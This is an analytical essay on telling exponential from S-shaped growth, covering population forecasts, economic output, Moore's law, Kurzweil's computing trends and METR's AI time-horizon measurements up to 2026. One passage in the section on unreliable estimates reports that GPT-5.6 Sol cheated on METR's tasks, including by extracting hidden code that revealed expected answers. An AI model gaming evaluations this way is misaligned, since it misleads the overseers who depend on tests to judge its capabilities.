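Their reasoning resembles Kurzweil's. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead become better at feeding itself. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N. In their fit, the number of people added each year is proportional to N to the power 2.01, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. On this curve, the population doubles each time the time left before it becomes infinite falls by about half.

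The actual figures in the table are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the formula's population figures were too low. Stuart Umpleby called his 1987 follow-up in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday. For a generation, therefore, the formula had passed an out-of-sample test, a check against data not used to fit it. It then failed within a few years, giving a figure about 12 per cent too high in 2000 and more than three times the actual population in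 2020.

The growth rate would have shown earlier that the formula was failing. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas the formula required it to keep rising, to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate was below the formula's from the late 1970s, but the population was by then so far above the formula's curve that the curve took nearly two more decades to overtake it. The growth rate is therefore a better test than the level of whether a trend is still accelerating, and this applies to Kurzweil's curves for computing too.

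*End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the formula failed because it leaves out finite resources. That would explain why growth had to stop eventually, but not why it slowed when it did. Population growth slowed because couples chose to have fewer children as people became richer and healthier and more girls went to school, not because food ran out. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to less than half that.

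Kurzweil defends his own trends in his email to Drum by arguing that a forecaster may extend an exponential trend after showing that it won't level off. He says this is why he studied the limits that matter and energy place on computation. But population growth began to slow with plenty of physical room left, so a trend can also end because the people behind it start to want something else.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also described their extrapolation as small. They said it went only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, meaning about 69 more years after a record of almost two thousand. But in their equation, the population doubles infinitely many times in those years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

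### Long-run economic output

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides economic history into three periods of exponential growth. The economy of hunters and gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. A doubling took at least 8,000 human generations in the first period, 30 to 36 in the second and about half a generation in the third.

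These figures are among the best evidence against the objection from pace. They don't depend on a list of great events, and they show that the usual pace of change has changed by a large factor twice. Someone in 1500 who inferred from the previous five thousand years that no economy could double in one lifetime would have been wrong.

Hanson then estimates the effect of another such change. The step from farming to industry made doublings 60 times as fast, and a speedup of that size now would mean one every three months. The step from foraging to farming made them about 280 times as fast, which would now mean one about every three weeks. He suggests machine intelligence as a possible cause of such a change. But two earlier steps, thousands of years apart, are a very small sample and give little basis for predicting when a third will come.

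David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a continuous curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His 2020 model allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

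The date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but it adds less support than it seems to. Nobody recorded world output in antiquity, so economists reconstruct it by multiplying estimated population by a guess at income per person, which hardly changed for most of the period. The early part of Roodman's series is therefore largely a population series, with much the same hyperbolic shape that von Foerster found.

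Both hyperbolas depend on a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The last step stopped holding when richer families began to have fewer children. The economist Robert Gordon points out that measured output growth also fell around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. World output now grows by a little over 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 22 years, slower than Hanson's 15. If the curve were a smooth hyperbola, growth should have kept accelerating through those decades. Hanson's separate periods of steady growth fit the record better, though his scheme gives no date.

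AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers. If machines can do research, an economy can turn extra output into more researchers by building computers, without waiting for a new generation of people. This is the strongest argument for expecting the old acceleration to return, but it depends on how well machines can replace people, and no series that ends in 2019 can show that.

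William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, looked for early signs of such a replacement in a study published in 2021. In his model, growth takes off if computers and software can easily stand in for workers, or if consumers shift their spending towards information goods. In the first case, the share of income going to owners of capital should rise and productivity should grow faster and faster. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital had both risen, but so slowly that a takeoff would still be many decades away. His data end before ChatGPT, so they can't rule out a more recent acceleration, though world growth of a little over 3 per cent shows no sign of one yet.

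## Telling an exponential from an S-curve: tests on technology data

Neither population nor output shows the steady acceleration that Kurzweil needs, so his date for the Singularity depends on technology, above all on the falling price of computing. Critics accept that computing has become enormously cheaper, but ask whether the trend is exponential or only looks that way because it is still on the lower part of an S-curve.

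### How late an S-curve shows itself

The logistic curve comes from one change to the equation for exponential growth. Let N be the growing quantity, t the time, r the early growth rate and K the ceiling:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Dividing both sides by N(1 − N/K) and splitting the fraction gives

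dN/N + dN/(K − N) = r dt

Integrating this gives ln[N/(K − N)] = r(t − τ), where τ is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling. Solving for N gives the S-curve:

N = K / [1 + exp(−r(t − τ))]

Long before τ, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and N follows the exponential E = K exp(r(t − τ)). Since N = E/(1 + E/K), the fraction by which the S-curve falls below the exponential, 1 − N/E, is exactly N/K. The S-curve is therefore 1 per cent below the exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent.

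If measurements scatter by about 20 per cent, a single reading can't reveal the gap until N is near 20 per cent of the ceiling. At that point exp(r(t − τ)) is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the midpoint is only two early doubling times away. The last column of the table assumes a doubling every 16.5 months, roughly the pace in Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2024.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Growth still to come | Time left until the midpoint |
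|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 9.1 years |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 5.8 years |
| 10% | 10% | 10-fold | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 20% | 5-fold | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold | none |

A long series of readings averages out some of the noise, but a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to fit it to the same data. The fitted line then tilts slightly, which hides some of the bend. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* similarly argues from the differential equation that early data can reveal the ceiling only through a small change in the growth rate. As the measured quantity grows from 1 to 5 per cent of the ceiling, that rate falls only from 0.99r to 0.95r.

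In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis uses this geometry against Kurzweil. He treats the supposed knee as the moment when an S-curve begins to depart from its exponential, and concludes that only about one more order of magnitude of growth remains. The third row of the table shows where that figure could come from. But the rule gives the ceiling only if the curve is starting to bend. Computing per dollar has risen far more than tenfold since 2005, when Kurzweil announced that the knee was near, so the curve can't have been starting to bend then.

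### Why a close fit proves little

Forecasters often defend a curve by citing its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. On a logarithmic scale, almost any quantity that has grown many thousandfold gives a value close to 1, because the overall rise is much larger than the bends.

A close straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale does little to settle whether growth is exponential, because the first half of an S-curve can produce one too. For example, nine noise-free readings from an exact logistic curve, one per early doubling time, can run from 0.4 per cent of the ceiling up to the midpoint. By the last reading, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value, yet a straight line through the logarithms of the readings has an R-squared of 0.995. Extended by another five early doubling times, the line is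 about 14 times too high.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used real data to test six formulas for predicting the cost of technologies. One of them, from Nordhaus, fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from their main comparison. It had enough adjustable parameters to fit chance variations in the past data as well as the trend.

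A better test plots the relative growth rate against the level. For an exponential, the graph is a horizontal line. For a logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so the graph is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling, K. For hyperbolic growth, it slopes up. A slowdown therefore appears as a downward slope, whereas a plot of the level over time can hide it because the level is already high. The growth rate also showed the failure of the 1960 population formula before the population level did.

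But growth rates are noisier than levels. If each reading is off by 20 per cent, the ratio of two readings is off by about 28 per cent. For a quantity that doubles every year, the measured growth rate is then off by about 40 per cent over one year, and by about 8 per cent when averaged over five. The test therefore needs several years of data. It also assumes that growth slows gradually, but for some technologies it stops abruptly.

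### Evidence that an exponential is real

Since fit alone is weak evidence, a forecaster needs other kinds. The table lists six that can help to distinguish an exponential process from an exponential curve that someone has merely extended beyond the data.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism | Why growth should be proportional to the level already reached | Whether the mechanism will keep working |
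| Out-of-sample success | That the curve predicts as well as describes | A bend after the test period |
| Comparison of rival curves | Which shape the data favour, after a penalty for extra parameters | Shapes that nobody tried |
| Growth in the inputs | Whether steady progress takes ever more people and money | How long the inputs can keep growing |
| Distance from known limits | Whether physics leaves room for more growth | Whether engineers can use that room, and whether buyers want them to |
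| Agreement of independent measures | That the trend does not depend on one yardstick | Errors that all the measures share |

None of these six kinds of evidence is enough by itself. The population formula had a mechanism and passed an out-of-sample test for a generation before it failed. Computing is a better case than most because researchers have looked for all six.

### How well technology trends forecast

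Nagy and colleagues tested their formulas by hindcasting. For each of 62 technologies, they fitted a formula only to the data available by some past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened later. The technologies ranged from transistors to beer, and their records were 10 to 39 years long.

The two most important formulas for falling costs are a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the latter in 1936 for aircraft. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues explain that the two performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows as exp(gt), then cost falls as exp(−wgt), which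 is Moore's law.

If production stopped growing exponentially, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. The database contains few technologies whose production shrank, so it provides little evidence about that case. Agreement between the two formulas is also weak evidence that any one forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that their errors usually go in the same direction and are similar in size.

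Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by an average of about 2.5 percentage points for each year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

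Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned such errors into probabilities. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it dominates long forecasts from short records. Farmer and Lafond checked the model on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. It matched the growth of the real errors once they allowed each year's shock to resemble the previous one.

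Their transistor series covers 38 years, during which the cost halved about every 17 months. If that rate continued for nineteen years, the cost would fall 13,000-fold. With their allowance for related shocks, the 95 per cent range runs from about 400-fold to about 440,000-fold. Each end of that range differs from the central estimate by a factor of about 33, which is only seven years of progress at this rate. An exponential can therefore give a rough date for reaching a given amount of computing, even when it gives a poor estimate of the amount in a given year.

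This supports Kurzweil's method more than his curve. The 13,000-fold figure is close to the gain he now reports for 2005 to 2024, and far below what his double exponential implied. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over longer periods found faster than exponential improvement, so he had some reason to choose a steeper curve. But a plain exponential would have been more accurate for the two decades after he published the double exponential.

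Two features of the study limit its relevance to the merger. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, among them nuclear power and crude oil, because the data did not show a reliable fall in cost, so their results apply to technologies that are already improving. Brain nanobots have no price record to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond also found some evidence that real progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

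Cheaper technology also doesn't have to make the whole economy grow faster. In an essay he discussed at Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling applied Kurzweil's doubling of innovation every decade to American productivity. If productivity had grown by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow by 7 per cent a year in the next decade and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. Actual growth in both decades was roughly 1.5 to 2 per cent a year. One reader objected at the time that if research brings diminishing returns, innovation could double without productivity growth keeping pace. The failed projection is therefore stronger evidence against a simple link between technology and output than against the trend in computing.

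### Moore's law and Tuomi's challenge

Moore's law began with five data points. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted them on a graph of components per chip, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts. He saw a doubling every year and extended the line to 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore writes in *Understanding Moore's Law* that people came to use the term for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic graph.

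In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the law had never been valid. His first complaint is that its meaning kept changing. Moore originally counted components on the chips that were cheapest to make per component, then switched to the most complex chips available. Others changed the measure to processing speed, and then to computing power per dollar. They also adopted a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore never claimed for the number of components.

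Tuomi then checked the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors, which rose from 2,250 in the first one in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000. A doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion. The two end points fit a doubling every two years quite well, but progress between them was uneven. Tuomi found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and 54 months for the Pentium families of the 1990s. The count then jumped because Intel moved memory, whose transistors can be packed more densely, onto the processor chip.

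Prices are more relevant to Kurzweil, who forecasts what a dollar will buy. Economists adjust computer prices for quality because a new machine does far more than an old one that sold for the same price. Tuomi compared several such estimates and concluded that the price of computing had not halved every 18 months in any period. But he converted yearly price falls into halving times incorrectly, as the table shows.

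| Estimate for personal computers | Fall in price per year | Halving time according to Tuomi | Halving time that the yearly fall implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

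A price that falls by 41 per cent a year is at 59 per cent of its starting level after one year and 35 per cent after two, so it halves in about 16 months. Tuomi's 24 months is the doubling time of something that grows by 41 per cent a year. With this corrected, the estimates by Berndt and colleagues show prices falling faster and faster, and by the late 1990s faster than the popular version of the law requires. That is what Kurzweil would expect. But Pakes's estimate gives a far slower fall for almost the same years. The halving times from independent measures of the same market differed by nearly a factor of three, which supports Tuomi's wider complaint that nobody knew how to measure the trend.

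Kurzweil replies that Moore's law is only the latest stage of a much longer trend, and that the price of computation matters more than the number of transistors. His updated list of machines in *The Singularity Is Nearer* starts with Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939, which performed about 0.000007 calculations per second for each dollar in 2023 prices. By 2023 a dollar bought about 130 billion calculations per second, an increase of roughly 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months.

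The growth-rate test is fairly favorable to Kurzweil here. Doublings took an average of 19 to 20 months before 2005 and 16 to 17 months afterwards, so growth became slightly faster as the level rose. The series shows no sign of a nearby ceiling. But the acceleration is much weaker than his double exponential requires. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that, by his own data, $1,000 bought a hundredth of the computing he had forecast. It projects that $1,000 will buy at most about 10¹⁹ calculations per second by 2045, while his argument for that date requires 10²⁶.

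Even the slight acceleration may come partly from the choice of machines. The newest entries are chips designed for AI, which perform huge numbers of simple, low-precision calculations, while the older ones were general-purpose computers. The calculations are not equivalent, and a buyer with ordinary software would have seen a smaller gain. *Moore's Law, past and future* places the fastest growth of computing power in the 1980s and 1990s.

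### What each doubling costs

An exponential trend can stay steady while the effort needed to sustain it grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated the number of researchers in the semiconductor industry by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year only because research effort grew by nearly 7 per cent a year.

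This bears directly on the exponent in Kurzweil's equations. Suppose that chips become harder to improve as they get better, and that this alone explains the extra researchers. Bloom's figures then imply that, with a fixed number of researchers, the rate of progress is proportional to the level reached raised to the power of about 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1 at which growth is exponential. Over nineteen years, chips would have improved about 70-fold if the industry had stopped adding researchers, compared with about 770-fold if research effort had kept growing as before. Kurzweil can accept these figures, since his model relies on growing resources, but humans or machines have to keep supplying the extra research.

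The industry's expectations may also have helped keep progress regular. According to Mollick (2006), many people regard Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms used it to set their production goals and then met them. Tuomi disputes that the law drove the industry. If it did, it can continue to do so only as long as firms think the next target is worth its cost.

#### Allen's complexity brake

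Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the same problem affects the science of the mind. In their MIT Technology Review essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they granted that hardware may continue to improve. But human-level AI also needs software, and they thought that writing it would require a detailed understanding of how the brain produces thought. They expected progress toward that understanding to slow as it advanced, because of what they called a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find, and the more elaborate their theories have to become. Faster computers would not fix that.

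Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that Allen mistook the brain's complicated appearance for a complicated design. The genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which contain instructions for building the brain. The brain has trillions of connections, so much of its structure must repeat the same patterns. He also denied that software stands still. Computers solved one planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

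The genome argument puts a limit on how much information it takes to grow a brain, given a working cell and a womb, but not on how hard that brain is to understand, because short instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. The software example is stronger, but it is a single benchmark, and many other programs gained far less.

Later developments support Kurzweil on one part of the dispute. Language models learned to write and to solve mathematical problems from large amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain, so progress in AI did not depend on neuroscience in the way Allen expected. Allen's complexity brake applies more strongly to the merger. A device that exchanges thoughts with an adult brain has to work with connections that one person formed over a lifetime, which the genome does not record.

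### Does a new technology always take over?

Kurzweil's long exponential depends on his claim that when one technology's S-curve flattens, another technology takes over. In computing, he counts five such technologies since 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. The change from tubes to transistors, his usual example, fits this account well.

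Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found a similar pattern within the integrated circuit. They fitted several curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They judged R-squared unsuitable for such curves, so they compared them using a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. An exponential with one change of rate scored −26, a curve with two S-shaped phases −40, and a series of six S-curves −46.

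In each of the six waves, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. Burg and Ausubel link several of the waves to inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1970 and deep ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. This is good evidence for successive S-curves. It is also good evidence for the point Modis (2011) makes against Kurzweil in *There Will Be No Singularity*, that periods of slow growth separate one S-curve from the next.

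The count of six S-curves is less reliable. Firms introduce new manufacturing processes every few years, so a yearly series of the densest chips tends to rise in steps even if laboratories improve steadily. A model with six S-curves can fit those steps closely without predicting when the next one will come. Burg and Ausubel's extrapolation, which they call speculative, has density levelling off after one or two more waves. Their data measure only density, but computing per dollar can improve in other ways.

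Aircraft are the best-known case against the claim. Speeds rose quickly after the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, and when propellers approached their limit, jet engines took over, much as Kurzweil's account would predict. Then the succession stopped, and the speed record for jet aircraft, about 3,500 kilometres per hour, set by the American SR-71 in 1976, still stands. Airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 747 did in 1970. As a reader pointed out in the discussion at Econlib, the newer 787 improves on the 747 but is not a revolution. Concorde was a successor, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise, and no airline replaced it.

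Clock rates, the number of steps a processor takes per second, are a harder case for Kurzweil because they belong to computing itself. Intel's chips went from 66 million steps per second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 58-fold rise in eleven years. Over the next twenty years, the clock rate of the fastest desktop chips rose only about 1.6-fold because faster chips ran too hot. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) reported that Intel's processors had not returned to their earlier pace of improvement ten years after it ended.

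This case also shows a weakness of the growth-rate test. In Tuomi's data, clock speeds rise slowly in the 1980s and much faster from about 1994. Someone who plotted growth against level in 2000 would have seen an accelerating trend and no sign that it would end four years later. The test gives a little warning before a logistic curve bends, but none when a technology abruptly reaches a limit.

Kurzweil can reply that engineers kept the number of calculations per dollar rising by putting several processors on one chip, and then by using graphics chips with thousands of small processing units. This is a fair answer for simulating a brain, because brains also do many slow things at once. But Burg and Ausubel note that only some tasks can be divided up in this way. For tasks that can't be, the new approach never took over from the old one.

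Kurzweil can also restrict the law to information technology, as he often does, which removes aircraft from the list of counterexamples. But Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies follow the same kinds of curve as other technologies, though they improve faster, so the data give no reason to think that computers alone escape the usual limits. The restriction also leaves out much of what the merger needs besides computing, such as surgery and manufacturing.

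Physical limits do not settle whether chips will keep improving. Burg and Ausubel cite calculations that put these limits many orders of magnitude beyond present chips, which leaves room for more S-curves. But a technology can level off well before it reaches its physical limits, as aircraft speeds did.

The takeover claim is hard to refute because a supporter can always switch to another measure or wait for the next technology. It would become testable if its supporters named the measure and the longest permissible lull in advance. For example, they could agree that the claim has failed if the inflation-adjusted price of running a fixed set of programs does not halve in ten years. By a rule like this, the claim has already failed for aircraft speed and clock rates, but not for calculations per dollar.

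Kurzweil's date is easier to test than his general law. In 2023, 1,000 dollars bought 130 trillion calculations per second. For the same sum to buy 10²⁶ in 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every seven months, reaching nearly 10¹⁸ for 1,000 dollars by 2030. If the pace since 2005 continues, 1,000 dollars will buy about 4 × 10¹⁵ by then, roughly 180 times less.

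## AI capability measurements of 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil counts calculations per dollar because he expects cheap computing to lead to machines as intelligent as people by 2029. Since 2025, researchers have had a more direct measure of what AI models can do, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests them. METR's graph of this measure seems to show exponential growth, but others have fitted an S-curve and a faster-than-exponential curve to much the same data. The dispute over the shape of technology trends therefore now extends to AI capability.

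### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mainly software tasks. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. For each model they fitted a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

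p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. This S-curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths and does not imply that progress over the years follows an S-curve.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 26 per cent chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. A time horizon is therefore a point on a gentle slope, not a limit beyond which a model always fails. It is also not the time a model can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

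The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that the graph for 80 per cent success has the same general shape but much lower values, and that METR has no data at 95 or 99 per cent. This objection affects the level of the horizon more than its trend. If β stays about the same from model to model, the horizons for all success rates double at the same pace.

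### How fast the horizon has grown

METR fits an exponential trend to leading models' time horizons by plotting the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then adopted a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time now depends strongly on the starting year of the fit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 95 per cent intervals of 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days for METR's first two fits. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days for the third.

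The last three columns of the table show when models would reach longer tasks under each fit. The projections start from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and use METR's later, corrected estimate of about 12 hours for that model.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 40 hours (a working week) | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
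| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

A single exponential would have roughly the same doubling time whichever year the fit started. Here the doubling time gets shorter as the fit starts later, and the first two intervals do not quite overlap, so growth probably did speed up. Kwa and colleagues suggested in early 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and later models bore this out, which makes it less likely that the faster growth is just noise picked out by choosing the starting date afterwards. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling and would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

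Time-horizon estimates also depend on the set of tasks. METR's estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours after the change of tasks and the correction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human working time is a good guide overall to how hard a task is for AI, with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Steady improvement could therefore appear uneven across that range when measured in human working time.

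Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that METR's human sample is too small and biased, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score every task, none involves other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. These features would not change the doubling time if they inflated every model's horizon by the same factor. But developers train models mostly on problems that a computer can check, so the gap between models' performance on test tasks and on real work may be growing. METR's doubling time would then be too short for real work.

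### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left to show where their success rate fell below half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a difference of about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

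METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with such estimates from the trend fit. The rule is sensible, but excluding models because their results are high also removes the evidence that would show growth speeding up.

Cheating also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to measure. According to METR (2026), it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The results on a few long tasks can change the estimate this much because METR has so few tasks of that length.

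METR addressed part of the problem on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

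### A curve faster than exponential

The forecasting group AI Futures Project assumed in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than its predecessor, infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, and the horizon would then be infinite.

For most quantities, reaching infinity would be a reason to reject the curve, as with the population formula of 1960, but a time horizon can be infinite. That would mean only that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, as an AI with every relevant human skill might. People don't need a new set of skills for each longer project, so someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a twelve-month one. This gives the faster curve a plausible mechanism, though it doesn't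 establish when the speedup should begin.

The record so far is mixed. The curve in *AI 2027* required an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August, a reader replying to tdo called its 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, METR's estimate then reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was early by only a few months. Naam also writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original scenario had models completing tasks several months long by late 2026. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates only 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

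### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve and put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. Their curve also fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

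That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in logarithms, which are roughly percentage errors. Suppose a curve misses a model with a horizon of 160 minutes by 10 per cent and a model with a horizon of 4 minutes by a factor of two. In minutes, the errors are 16 and 4, so after squaring, the first counts sixteen times as much, despite being much smaller in percentage terms. A fit in minutes therefore follows the latest few models closely and is barely affected by the first five years of data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

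Later models provide a better test, and the simple S-curve fails it. On a logistic curve the ceiling is twice the level at the midpoint. METR had estimated horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the midpoint in June must lie near 100 minutes and the ceiling near 200. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the preprint, and METR's corrected estimate for it is 12 hours, more than three times that ceiling, with 5 hours as the lower end of the interval. The new set of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third, which explains only part of the difference.

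Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the technique of training models to work through problems step by step. They put the midpoint of the first curve in November 2024 and of the second in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off, although it slows as each earlier one matures. For example, if two components each double every year, their product quadruples every year, and when one component stops growing, the product only doubles. This is close to Kurzweil's account of successive technologies, except that Ge and colleagues don't assume another one will arrive in time.

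The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts up to July 2026, so it was hard to distinguish them using earlier data. METR's November finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially is evidence against an early plateau, but four or five months is a short test period.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

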